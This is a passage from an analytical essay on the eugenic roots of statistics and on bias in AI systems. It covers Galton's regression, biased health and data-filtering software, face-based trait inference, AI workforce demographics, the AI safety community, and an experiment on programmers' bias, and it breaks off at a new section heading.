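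The usual way of fitting such a line predates Galton's work. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805, for calculating the orbits of comets.

The two-thirds rule was also awkward for a eugenicist. Galton admitted that it "tells heavily against the full hereditary transmission of any gift". He explained it by remote ancestors, who are average on the whole and dilute what the parents pass on. But his figures showed the same pattern from children to parents. A man 3 inches above average had parents only about 1 inch above it, and children cannot change what their parents inherited. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, adds that Galton also found the pattern within a single body, since very tall people have long fingers, but their finger length is less exceptional than their height. Remote ancestors could not explain that either. Galton's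 formula predicted well although his explanation of it was wrong, and a modern program can likewise predict well for reasons its makers misunderstand.

### Pearson's correlation and Fisher's flowers

Galton's height data gave a slope of two-thirds for predicting children's heights from their parents' and one-third for predicting parents' heights from their children's. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, replaces the two slopes with one number between −1 and 1. Here, r is the square root of their product, √(⅔ × ⅓), or about 0.47. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in children's heights that is associated with their parents' heights, here only 22%.

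Pearson thought that science should describe rather than explain causes, but he freely offered causal explanations himself. In 1904 he analysed teachers' ratings of thousands of pairs of siblings, found that the siblings resembled each other mentally about as much as they did in height, and concluded that mental traits and height were inherited in the same way. But siblings also share a home and a family reputation, so their teachers might have rated them alike regardless of heredity. Pearson nevertheless went on to say that Britain must change the relative fertility of its "good" and "bad" stocks.

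Clayton argues that correlation was designed to let eugenicists hint at causes while appearing only to report data. He shows convincingly that they used it this way, but in his own account Galton arrived at the idea while puzzling over heredity, which looks more like discovery than design. Correlation was also poorly suited to justifying sterilisation, because a eugenicist had to know what would happen if the state sterilised people, and no table of correlations can show that. Fisher understood the difference between correlation and causation when it suited him. Late in life, as a paid advocate for the tobacco industry, he objected that the correlation between smoking and cancer did not prove that smoking was the cause.

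Fisher's best-known contribution to machine learning is a dataset of iris measurements. He used it in a 1936 paper in the *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal that Pearson had founded. The dataset gives the length and width of the petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts beneath the petals) for 150 irises from three species. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of these four numbers that put the species' averages furthest apart relative to the scatter within each species. A botanist could then calculate this sum for a new flower and use it to guess the species. Many students have since trained their first classifier on this dataset.

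Fisher's method finds the score that best separates any groups someone has labelled, whether or not the groups exist in nature. Petal lengths are not eugenic just because of the journal's title, and botanists had other ways to check that the irises belonged to different species. But the method will also produce a score for photographs labelled "criminal" and "law-abiding", a distinction made by courts rather than found in nature.

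### A constable's ledger

Chan's history of data is mainly about records. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Predatory Data*, she presents the Chinese residents of Downieville, a Californian mining town, as the earliest population monitored through data collection, from 1890 to 1930. She attributes the monitoring to eugenicists in charge of public policy, who believed the community was "defined by hereditary vices".

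Bunk, a history website, describes a surviving ledger from the town that belonged to a constable, John T. Mason. It contains an index of names, followed by 176 photographs of Chinese residents that D. D. Beatty took in February 1894. According to *a land of shadows*, an essay on the pictures, nobody knows exactly what Beatty's instructions were, but he was clearly engaged in a kind of surveillance.

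This is good evidence of racial surveillance but weak evidence of eugenics. Federal law at the time required Chinese labourers to register and carry a certificate with a photograph, which may explain the pictures without any theory of heredity.

In an article for Political Research Associates' *The Public Eye* (2025), Chan herself describes a system older than Downieville's. Under the Page Act of 1875, Chinese women seeking to enter the United States had to submit photographs and documents to prove that they were not prostitutes. She says the law relied on eugenic arguments, but Congress passed it eight years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". More likely, racism against Chinese people came first, and eugenicists later gave it scientific respectability and used the records it produced. Chan's later examples fit eugenics much better. Henry Goddard, a eugenicist who tested arrivals at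 Ellis Island, concluded that more than 80% of immigrants who were not "Nordic" were feeble-minded, and Congress restricted immigration in 1917 and 1924.

Chan is most persuasive about how surveillance spreads. Governments try a technique on people with few rights, the public gets used to it, and officials then turn it on others. She sees this happening again in the United States. In 2025 the data company Palantir had a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that would combine tax filings, Social Security numbers and immigration records so officials could identify people to detain and deport. Reports soon followed that the government was discussing a similar database of citizens with Palantir.

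Citizens have reason to worry about that whether or not it comes from eugenics. Officials can merge tax records without believing that anyone inherits criminality. Donald Trump has repeatedly spoken of immigrants' "bad genes", which is a eugenic idea, but his speeches do not show that the idea is also in the software. To find out, a researcher would have to see which facts the system uses to select people.

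### Predicting the past

The media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun criticises the formulas themselves. In *Discriminating Data* (2021), she argues that prediction from correlation repeats the divisions of the past. Correlation works, she writes in a line quoted in *Big Bro*, Galloway's review of the book, by "making the present and future coincide with a highly curated past". The past is "curated" because somebody chose what to record.

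The book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, describes how Chicago police wanted a list of the 420 people most likely to kill or be killed. They counted anyone who had ever been arrested with a gun victim as closely tied to that victim. Robert McDaniel had one misdemeanour conviction, but he had once been arrested over marijuana with a childhood friend who was later shot dead. Officers came to his home to warn him, and he was afraid the neighbours would take him for an informer.

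The list did not need to mention race, because in a city as segregated as Chicago, a person's acquaintances largely reveal their race. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that the list did not reduce homicides, but people on it became nearly three times more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Predictions can also create the evidence that seems to confirm them. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, give a simple formula for software that forecasts where crime will happen:

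new forecast = (1 − γ) × old forecast + γ × share of recorded crime.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police have always searched the first one harder, so the software expects 60% of crime there. If patrols follow the forecast and officers record crime in proportion to their patrols, 60% of the new records will come from the first district. If the software gives new records a weight γ between 0 and 1, its new forecast is (1 − γ) × 60% + γ × 60%, which is 60% for any γ. Collecting more of the same data therefore never corrects the error. If extra patrols turn up disproportionately more crime, the error grows.

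Chun still sees a use for prediction. Climate scientists forecast warming so that governments can prevent it, and she would like people to treat machine learning the same way. Amazon once trained hiring software on its earlier hiring and found that the software favoured men. Chun would treat that result as evidence of how Amazon had hired. She also declines to call the tools inherently eugenicist and lists several differences, including that eugenicists thought about whole populations while today's systems focus on individuals.

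Galloway objects that the book depends on a contrast between good and bad uses of difference, and he asks how anyone can tell them apart. His objection is fair in theory, but in practice people often can. For example, Chicago's list was meant to prevent killings and failed to do so.

### What comes along with the formulas

Statistical methods that eugenicists developed can serve other purposes. Epidemiologists, for example, use Pearson's coefficient to trace the effects of pollution. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the eugenicists' assumptions a particular system still contains than whether its methods came from them.

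One assumption was that people's traits are fixed, which regression does not require. Galton's two-thirds described certain British families of his time, and the number might have been different with another diet or in another century. Clayton borrows an example from David Moore and David Shenk, who imagine a neighbourhood where every house with a space heater catches fire and no other house does. Statistically, the heaters explain 100% of the difference. But builders had used flammable paint on all the houses, and the calculation misses the paint because it never varies. In the same way, a program may link poor exam results to particular children when every school in the data is badly heated. Anyone who reads the score as a fact about the child is again assuming that traits are fixed.

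Eugenicists also ranked people on a single scale. Software that has to choose needs some way to rank its options, and it is reasonable for a hospital to treat the most urgent cases first. Ranking is more dangerous when a score has a grand name, such as "quality" or "risk", and people use it for more than it measures.

The assumption that the past decides the future is the hardest to leave behind, because a trained model can predict only if new cases resemble old ones in some respect. This does no harm when the model classifies irises, but when it makes predictions about people, much depends on how institutions respond. A school that expects a boy to fail can offer him a tutor or ask him to leave.

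### Whose writing counts as good

Developers of language models start with far more web text than they want, much of it spam, repeated boilerplate or pornography. To filter it for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. The classifier rated a page as high quality if it resembled the first group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They then used linear regression to see which schools scored well. An average score one percentage point higher went with any of the following:

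- an urban share of the local population 14 points higher;
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher;
- homes worth twice as much;
- a school four times the size.

Each effect is small, but they add up. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But the factors in the analysis accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored slightly higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on wealth. Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

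The filter's scores also didn't match any other measure of quality the researchers tried. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and low scores to poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes. On essays from an English test for foreign students, its scores depended far more on which question the student had answered than on the essay's grade.

So "high quality" meant roughly "like an encyclopedia or a news site". That may be a sensible preference for a program that answers factual questions, but calling it "quality" obscures that it is a preference. The developers picked examples of good writing, and the people who write encyclopedias and newspapers are not a cross-section of the public. This did not require anyone at OpenAI to look down on rural teenagers. The filter scored pages rather than the students themselves, and OpenAI deliberately kept some low-scoring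 pages. Still, models probably learn less from people who write as these students do.

Filters have changed since. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, a language model graded several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the grades. This is closer to what Gururangan and colleagues recommended, because its purpose is explicit and others can dispute it. But the grades come from a model that was itself trained on filtered text. The newspaper results may not apply to this filter, since a clear explanation of photosynthesis might score well wherever its author lives.

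In *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues found that filtering training data with a classifier improved models' performance on standard tasks without necessarily making them better at predicting the text developers had chosen as good. They doubt that such filters capture a meaningful notion of quality.

### Money in place of need

The best-known case of a bad label comes from American health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because billing records include it and sick people tend to cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave the Black patients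 lower scores.

Of the patients the software selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the disparity. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Training a program to predict chronic illnesses instead of costs had a smaller effect, but it still nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group.

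An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem because the program was doing its assigned task well. Ahmad and colleagues define label bias as the gap between the share of a group that truly qualifies for something and the share recorded as qualifying. If 30% of a group need extra care and 20% are recorded as needing it, the label bias is 10 percentage points. The true figure is usually unknown, but Obermeyer's team could estimate it because the hospital also had data on patients' actual health.

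The case also shows how a system can reflect a judgement of worth that nobody made. The developers did not have to think that Black patients deserved less care, because unequal access and treatment had already affected the bills they used to measure need.

By 2026 this had become a standard example. Ahmad and colleagues' review, which grew out of an undergraduate reading list, lists flawed proxies as one of three main ways bias enters health care software. They warn that findings from American data may not hold elsewhere, where the bias may even run in the opposite direction. Their definition of bias is less helpful. They count a system as biased if any widely accepted fairness measure shows a gap between groups, and since these measures can conflict, as they did for Amsterdam's welfare model, almost every system would qualify.

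### Character in a face

Galton tried to read character from faces too. In the 1870s he laid photographs of convicts over one another, hoping a criminal type would emerge, but the blended faces looked more respectable than the originals.

The idea that criminals can be identified by their faces came back with machine learning. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, reported that their software could use identity photographs to tell convicted men from other men with about 90% accuracy. Critics pointed out that in the published examples the men without convictions wore white collars and looked closer to smiling, so the software could have learned to recognise a shirt or an expression.

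Judging character from a face differs from face recognition, which tries to identify a person. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on photographs of members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with criminals. Chun notes that 39% of those 28 belonged to visible minorities, who made up only 20% of Congress. A better program could fix those errors because there is a right answer about whose face it is, but a face may not contain any information about character.

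Researchers still try to infer personality from faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate five personality traits from photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The estimates helped predict the graduates' pay and careers. The researchers warned that screening job applicants this way would raise ethical concerns about discrimination.

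The prediction may well be real, but it is weak evidence about personality. A photograph also shows skin colour, age, weight, teeth and whether someone could afford a good photographer, and employers respond to all of these. If managers promote men with square jaws, software that favours square jaws will predict promotions, and a company that hires by it will make the prediction come true again. Of the three choices, inferring character from faces is the closest to the old eugenics, because it treats a person's inborn appearance as a sign of their worth to others. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions, but the traits it lists do not include personality.

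### Finding discrimination with the same tools

Defenders of data methods can fairly reply that much of the evidence against biased software comes from statistics. Obermeyer's team found the disparity in patients' care by comparing scores with illness across thousands of records. A doctor who saw one patient at a time could easily have missed it. Gururangan and colleagues exposed a biased filter using a method that, like the filter itself, descends from Galton's formula.

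The same methods expose discrimination by people. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study of American mortgages in which lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 5.4 to 7.7 basis points more than white borrowers who were about as likely to repay. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference on a $300,000 loan is roughly $160 to $230 a year. No borrower could notice that from their own paperwork. Chun, though suspicious of correlation, points out that statistical analysis of police stops revealed racial discrimination in them.

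This complicates the case against collecting data about race. Downieville's constable kept a record of Chinese residents in order to watch them, but a hospital that did not record patients' race could not have discovered that its software was underserving Black patients. Chun similarly argues that ignoring race often preserves racism.

Exposing discrimination also depends on access to information about the system. Obermeyer's team had the hospital's records as well as the program's scores. Gururangan and colleagues had to reconstruct OpenAI's filter from a written description, and they used a public imitation of one of its training sets because the original was unavailable. A job applicant rejected by a company's software usually has neither the records nor a description of the software.

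## Who builds AI and whether it changes the results

Unlike that applicant, the developers can find out how the software works. Critics say these developers are too few and too alike.

This complaint conflates who the developers are, how few people control them, and whether either fact changes what they build. Good translation software might come from a company that employs people from ninety countries but lets its founder make every decision, or from a cooperative of fifty men from the same university who vote on everything.

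Writers on AI often assume that the makeup of a development team affects the software it builds. Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, repeat the claim that a lack of diversity in development teams is "a root cause of algorithmic bias". Their review covers 18 publications and does not measure any team's software. Fifteen of the 18 also urge developers to involve Indigenous people in design. Someone could support that because they believe communities should govern their own affairs, even if it did nothing to reduce bias.

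### Who the developers are

Women are a minority in every recent count of the AI workforce, but the counts cover different groups of people. LinkedIn analysed about 15,000 companies in 27 countries (Carrier Management, 2026). WomenTech Network has collected other recent figures. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 people who had spoken or published at AI conferences.

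| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| AI roles at companies outside the AI industry | 31% | Carrier Management |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% | Carrier Management |
| People newly hired into American AI roles, 2025 | 26% | WomenTech Network |
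| American AI experts surveyed in 2024 | 21% | McClain and colleagues |
| Executive posts in the AI industry (women with AI backgrounds) | 13% | Carrier Management |

Women made up half of the people hired into non-AI jobs in the United States in 2025, and about 19% of executives outside the AI industry. The typical AI job in the United States pays more than twice as much as other jobs, so women are missing out on a lot of money. That is a good reason to make hiring fair, whether or not hiring more women would improve the software.

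The evidence is less clear on whether the gender gap is closing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no meaningful progress among AI researchers and developers in any country since 2010. Women make up only about 30% even in Saudi Arabia, Australia and Canada, where their share is relatively high. But Down To Earth's *AI risks deepening gender gaps in workforce, warns World Economic Forum* cites LinkedIn data showing that the gender gap in AI skills narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. These findings could both be true, because a marketing manager who learns to use a chatbot can add an AI skill to her LinkedIn profile without becoming a researcher.

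Figures on race are much scarcer. Of the experts who answered Pew's survey, 50% were Asian, 32% white, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Pew did not design the survey to measure the workforce, and only 12% of the people it tried to reach took part. Still, the sample suggests that many AI researchers in America are Asian and very few are Black or Hispanic, so the critics' usual description of them as "white men" is a poor one.

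The sample was also highly educated, as 86% had postgraduate education and only 2% had not finished college. None of these counts measures parents' wealth, although wealth is Ruha Benjamin's main concern.

The field is broader by nationality. The AI Index counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*. The count probably misses many Chinese researchers, because China is not in the top three even though the same index ranks it first for AI publications. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which may eventually make American teams less international.

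The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, is less racially diverse. In its 2020 survey, 71% of respondents were men and 76% were white. Those figures are old and cover only people who chose to answer.

Anyone who wants to know whether a team's make-up affects its models needs information about both, and companies now publish less about each. Google, Microsoft and Meta used to release yearly breakdowns of their staff by race and gender, but all three had stopped by the end of 2025. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 without their training code.

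### How few people are in control

Control of AI is much more concentrated than the workforce. Companies working alone produced 87 of those 95 notable models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for being advanced, historically significant or widely cited, so it does not include every model.

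Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, argue that this concentration affects what researchers can say. In *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), which opened a collection of papers on AI and power, they write that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to constrain mainstream computer science publications. In their view, influence over how people discuss the AI industry is a kind of power that computer scientists cannot name in their own journals.

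Their direct evidence comes from authors who had struggled to get published. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the two editors about how the collection came about. Metcalf said they had asked contributors for the reviews their papers had received elsewhere. Many reviewers had objected that a paper named power, was too negative about the AI community or generalised too much about people.

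That is suggestive, but authors who have had trouble getting published are not the best judges of their reviewers, and the claim may be too general. One exception is Birhane and her colleagues' study of the values in influential AI papers, which criticised the field severely but appeared at a computing conference. Burrell and Metcalf would have a stronger case if someone compared how reviewers treated critical and uncritical papers of similar quality.

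Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), in *AI for Just Work*, quote a phrase now central to the critique, that "a small and largely homogeneous group of people" shapes the field's main vision. They describe that vision as replacing human workers and raising productivity. They suggest it could dominate even if most researchers want something else, because reviewers decide which papers appear, funders decide which projects continue and employers decide who gets promoted.

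This explanation strengthens the claim about control but weakens the claim about the make-up of the research workforce. If reviewers, funders and employers keep rewarding the same goals, a company can hire a much more varied group of researchers and still get the same kind of work.

It also fits Torres's concession that many people working on AGI do not share the utopian visions behind it. In Hendrix's interview, Torres mentions contacts at DeepMind who simply work on particular problems. Metcalf similarly thinks most AI research is practical and useful but lacks the money and attention that grander projects get.

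But Torres also says that "white men at elite universities like Oxford" and in Silicon Valley created almost the whole vision. This is too simple even for DeepMind, Torres's own example. Its three founders were Demis Hassabis, whose mother is from Singapore, Mustafa Suleyman, whose father came from Syria, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander. All three were men, but a shared outlook explains more in their case than race does, since at least two of them were already interested in superintelligence.

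The account also leaves out China, which released 30 of the 95 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Alibaba's executives had reasons to want powerful AI that did not depend on Oxford philosophers. If companies with such different leaders and governments are building similar systems, competition, profit and the available technology probably explain much of the similarity.

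### How the AI safety community came to share an outlook

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), part of Burrell and Metcalf's collection, describes how people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk merged into an influential "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper uses "AI safety" to mean the effort to deploy advanced AI while reducing its gravest risks.

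They looked at four activities that hold the community together:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of how AI will develop;
- research papers on AI safety;
- competitions with prizes for good ideas.

To illustrate how these work together, they imagine a computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about humanity's future. These persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk, so she joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Her friends, her reading, her career advice and her idea of a good research question now all come from one community.

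Money made the community grow faster. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave large grants to people and organisations in it, until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed told Hendrix that some grants paid for computer science professors to spend a term on research instead of teaching, and that the professors did not look into the funders' aims. She also met people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

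The student in the example could be a woman from any country. The study describes a group of people with similar outlooks, which people of any gender or race can acquire. Recruiting more women through the same forums, reading lists and funders would change the survey figures more than the ideas.

Other fields also have their own journals, prizes and career paths, and people don't usually worry that heart surgeons mostly talk to each other. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other AI communities in depth, so their study cannot show that this one is unusually closed. There are still two reasons to worry more about this community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes, in summarising the study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has great influence on policy. Metcalf says that effective altruist and longtermist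 non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism, which makes the influence harder for outsiders to notice.

However, the community was never as uniform as it looked from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the standard view that the main danger is an AI with the wrong goals taking over, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each opinion is.

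*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that the field has also broadened in response to criticism of its ideological sameness, taking in work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, including the people and institutions around a model. But the split between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms, remains. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats the two as separate silos that use some of the same words, including "alignment", with different motives.

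A closed community can also be right. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that, by forming their own community, researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems but also lost some of its strengths. When few academics took the prospect of very capable AI seriously, people who did needed somewhere to work on it. Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that policymakers were losing time on speculative risks, a judgement that has become harder to defend as models have become more capable. But a group that was right about how fast AI would improve can still be wrong about what to do, and people outside it may know more about how a policy would affect them.

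### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same task and compared the results to learn whether the make-up of a team changes its software. Most were taking an intensive university course, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The engineers were 71% male, 52% East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian, and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

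Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from biographical facts like those on a job application. The engineers trained their programs on data from an international test of adult skills, then applied them to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew those people's actual scores, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also included pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether a program rated them differently.

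The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- One group received biased training data, in which the people included were not a fair sample of the population.
- Another received data without that problem.
- A third received the biased data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a plain explanation of how to correct for an unfair sample.

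Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did not reduce their bias. The technical advice reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

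The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. This counts against the idea that companies can fix biased software just by hiring different programmers.

VentureBeat covered the result under the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but the article explains further down that individuals were about equally biased across race, gender and ethnicity. The actual difference was that engineers in the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

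The experiment could easily have missed a difference between Black or Latino engineers and others, because only about 20 of the 400 participants were Black or Latino. Many participants were also beginners, though 31% of those on the course had already worked as software engineers for a well-known company.

A bigger limit is that the researchers had already chosen the purpose, the data and the measure of success, which are the choices critics care about most. The hospital software used costs in place of medical need, so a programmer of any background who predicted costs accurately would have disadvantaged Black patients. A different team might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. The experiment could not test whether different teams would raise such questions, because the engineers were not free to reject predicting mathematical ability from a job application as a bad idea.

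Cowgill and colleagues give good evidence about programmers who carry out a fixed task, but little about people who choose the task. A better test of the critics' claim would give mixed and uniform teams the same social problem, let them choose what to predict and which data to collect, and compare the effects on the people concerned.

### Why mixed teams can still be more accurate

Even if women and men individually write equally biased code, mixing them can reduce bias if they make different mistakes. If one program rates a candidate too high and another rates her too low, the average of the two may be about right, but averaging does not help when both rate her too high.

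Suppose k engineers each write a program. Each program's errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter, and the errors of any two programs have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the k errors is made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Taking the average divides the total by k², which gives

variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] ÷ k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

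The correlations in this table are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| Engineers (k) | Variance if ρ = 0.6 | Variance if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.80σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 10 | 0.64σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 100 | 0.604σ² | 0.208σ² |

Averaging the estimates of two engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 gives a slightly more accurate result than averaging those of a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more people of the same sort soon makes little difference, because the variance of the average can never fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between their errors and σ² is the variance of each person's error.

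In the experiment, averaging two men's predictions left their shared errors in place. A man's and a woman's predictions were equally good but had uncorrelated errors, so averaging them cancelled out some of the error. A mixed team can therefore be more accurate than a uniform team even if none of its members is better than anyone on the uniform team.

But averaging removes only errors that differ between programs. If every program rates women five points too low because all the engineers used the same faulty data, the average will also be five points too low. Mixing teams therefore improves accuracy more reliably than fairness. Most teams also write one program together instead of averaging separate ones, and if the manager always makes the final decision, the others' different mistakes can't cancel the manager's.

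Gender is also only a rough guide to who will make different mistakes. A company could get some of the same benefit by putting a statistician and a nurse on the same team, or people who learned programming in different ways.

The same reasoning makes concentrated control more worrying. Suppose ten employers each use hiring software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program and it gives her the same score each time, the chance is 10%. Each employer's software is equally accurate in both cases, but with the shared program, one in ten good candidates cannot get a job with any of them. Even if a large and varied team had written that program, those candidates could still be rejected everywhere, because every employer uses it.

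### How experts differ from the public

People's opinions may affect what they think is worth building, even if engineers' backgrounds do not affect their code. In 2024, Pew surveyed experts and put the same questions to 5,410 American adults chosen to represent the public.

| Opinion | Public | All experts | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 63% | 36% |
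| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | 53% | 30% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% | 81% | 64% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, and male experts far more so than female experts. Among the public the gender gap was smaller, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect on the country. Female experts were also much more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and people getting false information from AI. This is the best evidence that having more women in AI could change which problems get attention.

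If half of the AI experts were women and each gender's opinions stayed the same, the experts would still be much more optimistic than the public. The share expecting a positive effect would fall from 56% to about 50%, compared with 17% of the public. Women in AI were also more optimistic than men outside the field.

Among experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to go into the field, and those who work in it have more to gain. Experts also know more about AI, so their optimism could be partly justified. But an engineer can know how a model works without knowing whether a cashier will find another job.

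The two groups gave similar answers on other questions. In each, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions. Similar shares wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and most people in both groups had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked that confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. McClain and colleagues reached few of the people who make the biggest decisions, since only 21% of the experts worked for companies and 40% were students.

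Three-quarters of the experts surveyed thought AI designers considered men's experiences and views at least somewhat well, and 44% thought the same about women's. Among male experts, 50% said designers considered women's views well, compared with 27% of female experts.

Half the experts surveyed were Asian, but only half of all the experts thought designers considered the views of Asian adults well. The figure was 73% for white adults, 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults. These opinions don't show what designers do, but they suggest that a group can be well represented among AI researchers without broad agreement that designers consider its views well.

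### Whether different people would decide differently

A person's background makes some opinions more likely but doesn't determine them. Carrier Management names Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, as one of the few women at the top of an AI company. Timnit Gebru, who wants researchers to give up the pursuit of AGI, did her doctorate in Li's laboratory at Stanford. Both women immigrated to the United States and trained in the same field, yet Li runs an AI company and Gebru is among the industry's harshest critics. People with very different backgrounds can also share an opinion, as W. E. B. Du Bois and Winston Churchill did in supporting eugenics.

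Critics can reply that averages still matter, as the gap between male and female experts shows. A company that hires many women will probably hear more doubts than one that hires few, even though some of the women will be enthusiasts. That is a good reason to hire broadly, as long as nobody expects each new employee to speak for everyone of her gender or race.

Someone hired to look for problems also needs some power. Google hired Gebru to help lead its team on the ethics of AI, and in 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She left after a dispute over the demand. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. The company had employed a Black woman to look for problems and was still free to ignore her. Amsterdam's welfare officials likewise consulted benefit recipients and then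 went ahead against their advice. Giving the public a real say over AI requires rules about who can stop a project, as well as a more varied staff.

Defenders of the industry can also point out that its leaders disagree in public. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

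Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction. He compared regulating AI over such fears to regulating jet aircraft in 1925, before jets existed. He also argued for releasing AI models openly, so that a few companies would not control the technology.

People at the top of AI disagree about whether it could kill everyone, a question about as important as any. This is evidence against the crudest version of the critique, in which they all think alike. But commercial interests may have influenced both sides, since strict rules could have hampered Meta's open models and protected its rivals.

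All four men worked for companies trying to build extremely capable AI. They argued about how dangerous it would be and who should control it, but not about whether to build it. The public was much less hopeful than the experts about having more AI at all, and none of the four argued for that view.

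## Whether "eugenic" is the right word

Critics who call AI eugenic mean something more specific than that too few people are in charge. A few executives can make a decision for everyone without being eugenicists, just as a government can flood a valley without thinking the villagers are an inferior breed. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how they define the word, and what they count as eugenic ranges from compulsory surgery to a feeling of shame.

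### From narrow definitions to broad ones

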